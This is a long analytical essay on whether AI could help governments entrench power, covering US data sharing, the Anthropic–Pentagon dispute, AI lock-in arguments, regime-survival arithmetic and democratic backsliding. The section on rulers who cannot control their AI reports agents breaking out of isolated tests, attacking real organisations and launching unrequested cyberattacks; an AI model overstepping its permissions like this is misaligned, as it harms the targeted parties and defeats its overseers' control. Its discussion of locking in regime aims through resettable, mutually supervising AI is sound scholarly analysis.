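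Peterson finds that more standardisation can be helpful at first and harmful later. These invented figures show the pattern:

| Standardisation | Open abuse succeeds | Disguised abuse succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 10% | 55% |
| Medium | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| High | 15% | 40% | 49% |

Going from low to medium prevents a lot of open abuse, but going on to high prevents little more and makes the system much easier for insiders to learn.

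In Peterson's model, records that help outsiders see what happened always reduce the risk, so Peterson doesn't conclude that governments should keep fewer of them. The danger comes from predictable approval tests that insiders can reuse across agencies. Reforms often increase such records and tests together. A later democratic government may repair the system only partly, because rebuilding it is expensive and public services depend on it.

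Peterson's argument is theoretical and has no data from a real agency behind it. Clearer rules could also shrink the grey area that insiders exploit, and Peterson accepts that this might cancel the effect. A log of 200 slightly different drafts would also be powerful evidence against a government if a court or legislature could obtain it.

### Joining government databases

An AI system can learn more about people if their records are in one place. On 20 March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, which told US agencies to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified agency records. It also called for federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated aims were to reduce waste and duplication and to detect fraud. Officials can use combined records to find people who claim the same benefit in two states, but also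 to look up a critic's address, income and spouse's citizenship.

The order binds agencies only as far as the law allows. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the sharing of personal records and requires agencies to publish notices about the records they keep. Inspectors general can audit the agencies, but Trump had dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. People can also sue if they find out that an agency has shared their data.

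In June 2025 the Supreme Court let staff of Trump's cost-cutting unit, the Department of Government Efficiency, use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the trial court that some of the government's earlier statements about this work had been wrong. Staff had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved, and one staff member had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to examine voter rolls and overturn election results. The Supreme Court did not have this information when it ruled.

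Courts were also slow to stop the sharing of tax data. In November 2025, a federal judge provisionally blocked the Internal Revenue Service from sharing addresses with immigration authorities, but the agency had already handed over about 47,000 addresses that summer.

The Netherlands had a similar dispute over a system called SyRI, which combined records on work, taxes, benefits and housing to identify people who might be committing fraud. The government kept the risk model secret so that people couldn't change their behaviour to avoid detection. Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could verify how the system worked. The government stopped using it and didn't appeal.

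The Dutch judges never saw SyRI's risk model. They treated the secrecy itself as a reason to stop the system, which is a useful precedent for courts that can't understand or inspect a government's AI. But this check took about six years to work, since SyRI's legal basis dated from 2014.

### The dispute over military limits

AI companies can object to how a government uses their AI. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two sides then failed to agree on how the department could use the company's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted access for all lawful purposes.

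On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws and barred its products from the department's contracts. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), gives the government's reasons. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

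The department's position has a reasonable democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But the government's own lawyers would usually be the first to decide whether a secret use of AI was lawful, and others might not learn of it in time to disagree.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal court in California struck one down and permanently blocked it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

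Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case covers risks from an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person". The appeals court in Washington therefore didn't require the department to show that Anthropic meant any harm. It also concluded that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case also required malicious intent.

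The courts could inspect the department's reasons, but the appeals court asked only whether they were reasonable. Steptoe notes that the appeals court resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour because of national security. The court also excused the department for skipping notice procedures that the law requires. It ruled 206 days after the designation and five days before the department's deadline to stop using Anthropic's products.

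The exclusion still applies to the department's contracts, although contractors have to remove the products only when officials tell them to in writing. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's decision. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could now use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans. A company that wants military contracts has a strong reason not to ask for limits like Anthropic's and not to train its military models to refuse many orders.

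### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of supervision. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an external auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems.

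Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord's terms could later become law. Executives from Microsoft and Palantir, both major government suppliers, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

The accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, so the companies can choose who inspects them. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors would check the companies' controls, but none of the four layers covers what a government agency does with a model after buying it.

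On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is meant to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists senior officials from the Defense Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office as vice chairs. The members include Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

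Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) reports that Clayton argued "the risk of not being first is high". Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing. But he said the government should independently verify companies' safety claims, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force is considering whether to make companies report incidents. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton gives the example of Anthropic's AI agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing.

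These proposals could make AI companies more accountable to the executive, but they would do little to hold the executive itself accountable. The Force can only make recommendations, and none of the members named so far is a legislator, judge or auditor. The Force will advise on supervising AI companies, and one of its members, Hegseth, runs a department that is in court against one of them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

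The Force differs from the fictional Oversight Council in that it doesn't run AI development, its leading members are publicly known, and none of them is an AI company executive. It would be more like the Council if it classified its findings or relied on the AI companies' own models to assess them.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). On 5 November the Justice Department set up a related task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects that the Democratic majorities elected that month will investigate the technology companies'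 dealings over the previous two years. If Congress can obtain the records, these investigations could also show how the government has used the companies' AI.

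## Could such a regime last indefinitely?

A late investigation of a government can still matter if the government is sure to lose power some day. Some writers fear that AI could remove that certainty, but they make three different claims. One is that autocracies will last longer, perhaps 40 years instead of 14. Another is that a regime could rule one country for many centuries while other countries remained outside its control. The most extreme is that a regime could rule the whole world permanently. Evidence about Chinese surveillance and oil money bears mostly on the first claim, while the best-known theoretical arguments are about the last.

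### Caplan on succession

The economist Bryan Caplan made an early case for the danger of lasting totalitarian rule in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Totalitarian regimes try to remake how their subjects think and live. Caplan asked whether the main ones ended quickly by necessity or by luck, and thought luck had a lot to do with it. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and he believed that a less aggressive Hitler would have stayed dictator for life, as Stalin and Mao did.

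Caplan argues that the Soviet and Chinese systems softened because Stalin's and Mao's successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. Caplan thinks bad results had little to do with these reforms, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. If he is right, these regimes could govern badly without losing power long before AI.

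Successors lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut off contact, as communist Albania did, but it would then fall behind its rivals in wealth and weapons. Caplan concluded that totalitarian rule would be far more stable in a world with no free countries. He had already written on the economics site Econlib (2005) that his two main worries were technology that solves the succession problem and movement towards world government.

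Caplan didn't expect better surveillance to make much difference, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year had been enough to keep a nation afraid. He thought the main threat to a regime came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He worried more about brain scans that could expose those sceptics, genetic selection for obedience, and medicine that kept a dictator alive. He discussed AI only in a footnote, responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan thought it highly implausible, given modern communications, that the country could keep its monopoly on the technology for long enough to do this.

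Caplan admits that he has very few cases, and that the Soviet bloc's collapses were connected and so count as roughly one. The answer also depends on whether a regime's aims have to last or only its hold on power. Mao's aims barely outlived him, but his party still governs China 50 years after his death, and Chinese citizens can't vote it out.

### How long a regime survives at a given risk

The annual risk of collapse is the probability that a regime which has survived so far ends within the next year. If that risk stays constant at *r*, the chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*, and the median survival time is

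$$t_{\text{median}} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-r)}$$

A regime with a 5% risk of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 14 years, which is close to the historical median. At an annual risk of 1%, that rises to 69 years, and at 0.1%, to 693. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be below one in a million.

Suppose the 5% consists of 2 points for coups, 1.5 for uprisings, 1 for failed successions and 0.5 for foreign defeat. These numbers are invented, and adding them up treats the causes as separate, which they often aren't. But they show what happens when AI removes some dangers and leaves others:

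| What AI does for the regime | Annual risk left | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 14 years |
| Prevents all uprisings | 3.5% | 19 years |
| Prevents all uprisings and coups | 1.5% | 46 years |
| Prevents uprisings, coups and failed successions | 0.5% | 138 years |
| Prevents nine-tenths of those three | 0.95% | 73 years |

Perfect protection against protest adds only five years to a regime's life, because its generals could still overthrow it. Even a regime that had solved every domestic problem would probably fall within 150 years if foreign armies remained as dangerous as before.

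The same arithmetic helps reconcile two views of succession. Caplan treats it as the main obstacle to lasting rule, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would gain only about four years in power if nobody aged. In the invented example, removing succession alone cuts the risk from 5% to 4% and adds about three years. If AI has already dealt with coups and uprisings, doing so adds 92 years. Ageing may therefore matter little to most dictators today but a great deal to one who has eliminated the other threats.

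Nobody knows the true annual risk of collapse for a regime with advanced AI, and averaging the possible risks can understate its chance of lasting. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. At the average of 2.55%, the regime would have practically no chance of lasting 1,000 years. But at 0.1% it would have a 37% chance, and at 5% practically none, so its overall chance is about 18%. Someone who thinks permanent rule is unlikely can still worry about a modest chance that they have overestimated the risk.

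### The argument for lock-in

For years, the claim that AI could make such rule nearly permanent had little detailed support. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, conceded in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* that lock-in was one of the weakest parts of his case. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and could cite only informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

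Riedel then developed the argument with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They claim that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen set of aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but they state that this doesn't make such an institution likely.

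A ruler could leave behind an AI system that had spent years learning what he wanted. After his death, his successors could consult it on questions he never considered, which his writings couldn't settle. Digital files can also survive almost any accident if there are several copies. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage, the chance that most of them are damaged is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. Storing the copies on different continents would keep a single earthquake or fire from damaging them all.

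Keeping AI systems committed to the stored aims is harder, because a system's goals might change as it learns about the world. Finnveden and colleagues propose often resetting systems to a version the institution has tested thoroughly. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, explain the situation to each in a different order, and compare their answers. Systems with less exposure to new ideas would supervise those with more. Majority votes would remove random drift, but they wouldn't help if every copy drifted in the same direction.

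Finally, the regime would have to defend itself. An institution with uncontested military and economic power could produce more loyal AI systems than there are people, and use them to do every job it needed done. It would then no longer depend on soldiers who could refuse orders or workers who could strike. It could also watch for anyone building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. Finnveden and colleagues think natural disasters pose little threat, citing an estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that one destroys humanity or permanently wrecks civilisation. At that rate, the median wait for such a disaster would be almost 700,000 years. Machines that didn't need sunlight or crops could also survive most disasters that would kill people.

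### Rivals abroad

This defence assumes that the institution already dominates the world. Finnveden and colleagues claim it could last millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They argue that a world government is possible, and that its absence so far proves little because it hasn't been technologically feasible for very long. But they don't show how one regime would gain that dominance while others had similar AI.

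A regime without that dominance has to keep up with its rivals. If its economy grew by 1% a year and a rival of the same size grew by 3%, the rival's would be about seven times as large after a century. AI could solve Caplan's problem of disillusioned successors, since an AI system wouldn't abandon the regime's goals on learning that foreigners were richer, but the regime would still be falling behind. Freezing technology is one of the simplest ways to keep AI systems from encountering situations that might change their aims, but a regime with rivals couldn't safely do it.

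This objection is much stronger against world rule than against lasting rule in one country. A poor state with nuclear weapons, such as North Korea, can deter invasion. 80,000 Hours points out that a government could entrench itself at home with technology it bought, copied or stole, without ever having been ahead. Caplan also considered a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*. Each would need only to keep pace with neighbours that were also stagnating. The danger would be that one liberalised and made the others look bad.

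### Quarrels, costs and surprises

The founders of a lasting regime would have to agree on what its AI systems should do. A general, a party leader and the head of an AI company might all want a permanent regime, but each would want to control it. Finnveden and colleagues consider such disagreement a significantly larger obstacle than money. They suggest that AI might help to solve it, because the founders could build a system that enforced their compromise even after they stopped trusting one another. That would work only if each founder could check that nobody had given the system a secret loyalty.

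The founders would also have to decide whether anyone could change the aims later. If someone could, that power would be worth staging a coup for. Otherwise, the ruler couldn't correct his own mistakes, and a ruler used to getting his way may not want a machine that ignores him when he changes his mind. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost no one would build an institution whose goals they couldn't later revise.

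They reply that a ruler wouldn't have to choose permanence all at once. He might first build enough stability to survive a few decades, especially if AI was making wars and upheavals come faster, and add more later as he became surer of what he wanted. Much of the effort would come at the start, so going from decades to centuries might take fairly little more. This seems more realistic than a dictator writing rules for the next million years.

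Using AI to watch everyone would be expensive at first. When Finnveden and colleagues wrote, renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one full-time AI watcher for each of the world's eight billion people would have cost around $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year. They report that the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade, and they doubt that a dominant regime would need to watch everyone so closely. On these figures, cost might delay such a surveillance state but can't be relied on to prevent one.

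Events that the founders never imagined are a bigger difficulty. A system told to keep the Party in power might have to decide which half was the Party after a split, or whether digital copies of dead members could vote. Finnveden and colleagues admit that even fresh copies of the same system might answer some questions differently, depending on how someone explained the problem. They suggest that the institution could then pick a safe option and avoid the subject from then on, if necessary by stopping all philosophical and technological progress. They say they know of no credible objection that rules out total stability, but they can't identify every possible source of drift, and a single overlooked one could be enough to destabilize the regime over a million years.

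### Rulers who cannot control their own AI

Such a regime would need AI that does what it wants, and in 2026 the leading AI companies had trouble getting their own models to do what they wanted. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

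OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

None of these systems was trying to overthrow anyone. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored. But a system that went too far in doing its job could still endanger a ruler. A security system told to prevent coups might lock the ruler's own ministers out of the defence ministry, or flag the ruler's chosen heir as the most likely plotter.

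The regime described earlier, which has eliminated uprisings, coups and succession crises, has a 0.5% annual risk of falling and a median survival of 138 years. If its AI also has a 1% chance each year of failing in a way that brings the regime down, the median falls to 46 years. That is no better than if its AI were perfectly reliable but it had not solved the succession problem. A ruler who replaces his army with AI removes risks he understands but takes on one he may be unable to estimate.

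Veitch argues that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of autonomous AI. He compares them to a strict government that can't stop pollution from blowing across its border. His argument is mainly about law, which he thinks can't hold a machine responsible for what it does. That is less of a problem for a dictator, who doesn't need to find a system legally responsible before switching it off.

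Later AI systems may be more obedient. Finnveden and colleagues note that developers can test an AI system in thousands of simulated crises and may learn to read its reasoning directly, which no one can do with a general. A regime that wanted to last indefinitely would also have an easier task than an AI company, because human-level systems would be good enough and it could accept slow, expensive ones if they were reliable. The 2026 incidents happened in tests and training, partly because of mistakes in how people had set up the tests, and engineers can learn from them.

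However, a ruler can accept slow and expensive systems only after he has eliminated his rivals. Until then, if he waits for a more reliable model, he could lose to somebody who didn't wait. Newer models also haven't always behaved better. In simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Greater skill may explain part of that increase, since a model has to be capable of such an attack to carry it out.

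The incidents are therefore good evidence that a ruler couldn't count on AI to obey him now, but only weak evidence about whether he could in 2060. If he did lose control of it, his subjects wouldn't necessarily be freed. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people keep building more capable AI without learning to control it, the AI systems will probably end up ruling. If researchers do learn to control it, a dictator could use the same methods to make his own AI more reliable.

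### Published estimates

The few published numbers are personal judgements, and they measure different things:

| Source | Estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan | 5% | A totalitarian world government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 more |
| 80,000 Hours | 0.3% | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage over rivals and entrenches its rule, over roughly the next century |
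| Finnveden and colleagues | At least 20% | A society that stays stable for a trillion years is technically feasible, whether or not anybody builds one |

An 80,000 Hours profile estimates the chance of entrenchment at about 0.3% by multiplying three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes it possible, a 25% chance that someone tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. *Why Orwell would hate AI*, an 80,000 Hours newsletter by the same writer introducing the profile, also puts the chance at "much less than 1%".

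Caplan's much higher figure of 5% covers ten centuries, so it comes to about 0.5% per century if spread evenly. It depends heavily on whether a world government forms. He would lower it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall over the 1,000 years, and raise it to 25% if only one country remained. These numbers are consistent only if he thought a single world state was at most 20% likely, because 25% of anything higher would exceed 5%. He made the estimate long before today's AI, and he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

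Finnveden and colleagues observe that if the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance reaches 50% after 693 years. But the yearly chance needn't stay fixed, and people could also use lasting institutions to protect elections or basic rights.

None of these estimates is specifically about near-permanent rule in one country. 80,000 Hours suggests that a totalitarian takeover of one of today's great powers may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the distant future. Its 5% guess for success includes gaining a decisive advantage over rivals. A regime content to rule at home might not need that advantage, so the chance of near-permanent rule in a single country could well be higher than 0.3%.

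The mildest claim, that AI will make autocracies last longer, needs the fewest assumptions, but there seems to be no published estimate of its probability. AI systems wouldn't have to last forever or obey perfectly, and no one would have to conquer the world. If AI helped cut a regime's annual risk of collapse from 5% to 2%, its median survival would rise from 14 years to 34.

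## How well courts, legislatures, elections and the press hold

Stopping a government from entrenching itself is easiest while courts can still rule against it and voters can still remove it. Researchers have found that most democracies do not manage this once they have started to become less democratic.

### How often backsliding stops

In *How Democracies Prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) used V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, to look for every period since 1900 in which a democracy became much less democratic. An episode of backsliding begins when a country's score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it is included only if the total fall reaches 0.10. They count a democracy as having broken down if it becomes a closed autocracy, or an electoral autocracy that holds at least one election or lasts five years.

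Researchers found 96 episodes of democratic backsliding between 1900 and 2019. A democracy that was not already backsliding had only about a 2% chance of starting to in any given year. But of the 84 episodes that had ended, only 19 (23%) left the democracy intact.

*U-turns*, a 2025 policy brief from V-Dem, covers the years up to 2023 and counts only nine survivors. Most of the disagreement is about cases before the early 1990s, where Boese and colleagues count eight survivors and the brief counts one. From then on, Boese and colleagues count 11 and the brief counts eight. Part of the gap may arise because V-Dem recalculates its scores for every year each time it updates its data, and a small revision can move a country across a threshold. On either count, about four in five democracies break down once they start to slide.

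Many countries that become less democratic later recover. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) identified 98 turnarounds between 1900 and 2022, in which a country became less democratic and then started to recover within about five years. Turnarounds followed 48% of all declines, and 70% of those in the last 30 years. In 39 of the 44 turnarounds that began in democracies, democracy broke down before it recovered.

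*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) argues that these figures are too comforting. More than half of the 68 turnarounds that restored a country's earlier score began and ended in countries that weren't democracies. Within five years, nearly 90% of the countries that did return to democracy after 1994 had fallen below the level they regained. Mali and Malawi kept to theirs for five years, but both stopped being democracies in the sixth. This is a demanding test, because a country can fall below its regained level and still hold elections that the government might lose. But the results show that one good election is seldom enough to secure a lasting recovery.

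Democracies seem much more likely to recover if the decline stops early. In successful recoveries, the decline lasted about four years, or roughly one electoral cycle. V-Dem's brief found no democracy that had fully recovered from a breakdown after more than ten years of decline, with the possible exception of Bolivia. Hungary could become another exception, since its decline began around 2009 and voters removed Fidesz in 2026. Weak governments may fall early, which would produce the same pattern even if a longer decline did no extra damage. But if the length of the decline does matter, AI that helped an incumbent win one more election could do lasting harm.

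### Courts against legislatures

Boese and colleagues also tested which factors predicted whether democracies survived. Those with strong, independent courts were less likely to start backsliding and less likely to break down if they did. Long experience of democracy also helped at both stages. Wealth helped only before backsliding began, and democratic neighbours helped only afterwards. The strength of the legislature made no clear difference at either stage.

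*Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025) offers better evidence that legislatures can hold. It compares 22 countries that backslid with 13 where leaders of doubtful commitment to democracy took office but did little damage. The ruling party had a majority of seats at some point in 20 of the 22 countries that backslid, but in only three of the other 13.

Both findings can be right. Kaufman cites earlier work on 16 backsliding countries. In 14 of them, the ruling party and its allies controlled the legislature and used it to undermine the courts and other independent bodies. If a legislature protects democracy mainly by protecting judges, a statistical model that already accounts for the strength of the courts will show little additional effect from the legislature.

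Strong courts may not be essential for voters to remove a government. In Poland, V-Dem's rating of judicial independence fell from 3.65 to 0.99 on a four-point scale, but voters still ousted the government in 2023.

Boese and colleagues make no firm causal claims, and the ratings are open to dispute. Experts judge both the courts and the elections, so someone who thinks a country is becoming autocratic may rate both lower. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose, showed little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. Researchers at V-Dem replied that such measures miss subtle changes. Individual countries are also hard to classify. Kaufman lists India as having become an electoral autocracy in one table and as having stayed democratic in another.

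Almost all of this evidence comes from governments without advanced AI. It shows which checks have worked against ordinary politicians, but each relied on conditions that AI might change.

### Courts

To check a government, a court needs judges whom the government can't replace, evidence that arrives in time, and officials who carry out its rulings. Brazil had all of these when Jair Bolsonaro tried to overturn his defeat in the 2022 presidential election, and the high courts blocked him. The electoral court later banned him from running for office for eight years, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

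El Salvador's judges lost their independence much faster. President Nayib Bukele's party won a two-thirds majority in the legislature in 2021. On its first day, the new legislature dismissed the constitutional judges and appointed others. The constitution banned immediate re-election, but the new judges let Bukele stand again, and he won a second term in 2024. The legislature abolished presidential term limits a year later.

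Term limits have worked better elsewhere. Kaufman finds that fights over them helped to remove presidents in Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Zambia, though only where the opposition was strong. Citizens can see that a president has broken a term limit without understanding a budget or trusting a newspaper, so governments would find this kind of violation hard to hide with AI propaganda.

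In most other cases, AI would probably weaken courts. Rulings depend on officials obeying them, and AI systems that put the president's orders first might not comply. Courts also struggle when a government is secretive or acts quickly. AI could help judges decide cases faster, but a lack of time was not why the judges in El Salvador were defeated.

### Legislatures

Legislators need information about what the executive is doing, and enough of them have to be willing to act on it. In October 2016 the South Korean broadcaster JTBC reported that a friend of President Park Geun-hye, who held no public office, had received drafts of Park's speeches. Huge protests followed. In December, 234 of the National Assembly's 300 members voted to impeach Park, including dozens from her own party, and the Constitutional Court removed her three months later. (The same legislature voted down martial law in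 2024.)

Mexico's ruling party, Morena, controls the presidency and has a majority in the legislature. It used that majority to make judges stand for election, which Nord and colleagues say politicised the courts. Because legislators passed this reform themselves, they had all the information they needed about it.

Having the same AI as the ministries would greatly help a legislature that wanted to investigate the government but lacked information. It would make almost no difference to a legislature full of the president's supporters, because they don't want to find any wrongdoing.

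### Election officials and federalism

Independent election officials matter because they can announce publicly that the government has lost. V-Dem's brief reports that their independence and the fairness of elections helped bring about almost half of the recoveries from democratic backsliding between 2000 and 2023. Many governments, aware of this, have weakened the independence of the bodies that run elections.

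After the 2020 US presidential election, officials in Georgia counted the votes three times, once by hand, and each time found that Donald Trump had lost. In January 2021 Trump telephoned Brad Raffensperger, the Republican official in charge, and asked him to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than the margin of defeat. Raffensperger refused. By contrast, Venezuela's electoral council announced a victory for Nicolás Maduro in 2024 that the tally sheets contradicted.

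AI has fairly little effect on a count of paper ballots that party representatives can watch, but elections are more vulnerable before and after the count. Shortly before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls that used an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. AI could also produce so many complaints about voters' eligibility that a small election office couldn't check them all. But software could help an opposition party read and add up scanned tally sheets within hours, before a false result becomes widely accepted.

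Federalism also protected Georgia's officials, because it leaves American elections mostly to the states. Raffensperger worked for Georgia, so the president couldn't dismiss him. Federalism protects officials this way only if regional governments have their own elections, money and staff. Russia's regions lost much of this protection after 2004, when Vladimir Putin ended direct elections for governors and began nominating them himself. Direct elections returned in 2012, but candidates then had to collect signatures from local politicians, most of whom belonged to the ruling party.

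AI could weaken federalism without any change to the constitution. If every state used the same federal AI system to check its voter rolls, officials in Washington could affect every state's rolls by changing that system. States that kept their own systems and paper records would be much harder for Washington to control, but each would have to pay for work that a shared system would do once.

### Opposition parties, journalists and civil society

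Opposition parties need to organise, raise money and reach voters, and they do better when they cooperate. In Poland's 2023 election, the ruling Law and Justice party won the most votes, but three opposition groups together won a majority of seats and formed a government. In Nicaragua, Daniel Ortega's government arrested seven people who hoped to run against him in 2021, and he won easily.

An opposition that wins an election may still struggle to restore democracy. Bianchi and colleagues describe how Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which Law and Justice had filled with its supporters, obstructed the new government's reforms, while a president allied with the party used his veto. Chatham House expects similar institutional legacies to limit what Hungary's new government can do. New leaders may also want to keep the powers they inherit. Zambia's Hakainde Hichilema promised to restore democracy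 when he won in 2021, but his government has since stopped opposition parties from organising and passed an intrusive law on cybercrime. An AI surveillance system would be another tool for a victorious opposition to inherit and find useful.

Journalists need sources, an audience and an income that the government can't cut off. The JTBC report in South Korea shows what can happen when they have all three. Journalists can also lose these protections quickly. In Poland, Law and Justice passed a law in January 2016 that let a minister hire and fire the heads of public television and radio, and dozens of journalists and managers soon lost their jobs or resigned.

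Civil society groups can watch elections and organise protests, as Zambian groups did in 2021 when they helped make the vote credible. But governments can use administrative rules to shut such groups down. India tightened its rules on foreign funding in 2020, and thousands of organisations, including many human rights groups, have lost their licences.

Among the countries that Nord and colleagues found becoming more autocratic, the share with worsening repression of civil society rose from 49% in 2024 to 68% in 2025. Such frequent repression suggests that governments consider civil society groups a threat, but it doesn't show how much protection these groups provide.

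AI probably weakens courts, legislatures, elections and the press more than it helps them, at least where the government already has good surveillance. It could help officials use phone records and document logs to work out who spoke to a reporter or who is funding a new party. It also makes campaigning and research cheaper, which is most useful in countries where opponents can still work openly.

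### Rules on AI in campaigns

Some governments have responded with rules for AI-generated campaign material. The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. South Korea bans deepfakes from campaigns in the 90 days before an election. Brazil's electoral court banned campaign deepfakes in 2024 and required labels on other AI-generated material. Rules on political advertising can have larger effects than intended, as when they led Meta and Google to stop selling political advertisements in the EU before Hungary's election.

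Labeling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In an experiment published in 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about policy. They told some participants that an AI wrote the message, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no label. Most people believed the labels, but the message changed opinions by about the same amount in every group.

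A label on a fake video could help viewers recognise that the event never happened. But people who want to deceive voters won't add one, and labels on some videos could make the unlabelled ones look more trustworthy. Fidesz labelled its war videos and lost the election, but nobody knows whether the labels affected the result. There is also little evidence on whether bans reduce the number of fakes voters see.

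These rules mostly apply to advertisements, images and recordings, and would do little about slanted answers from an AI assistant. A regulator would have to test the assistant with many questions from many kinds of user, and the company could change the answers the next day.

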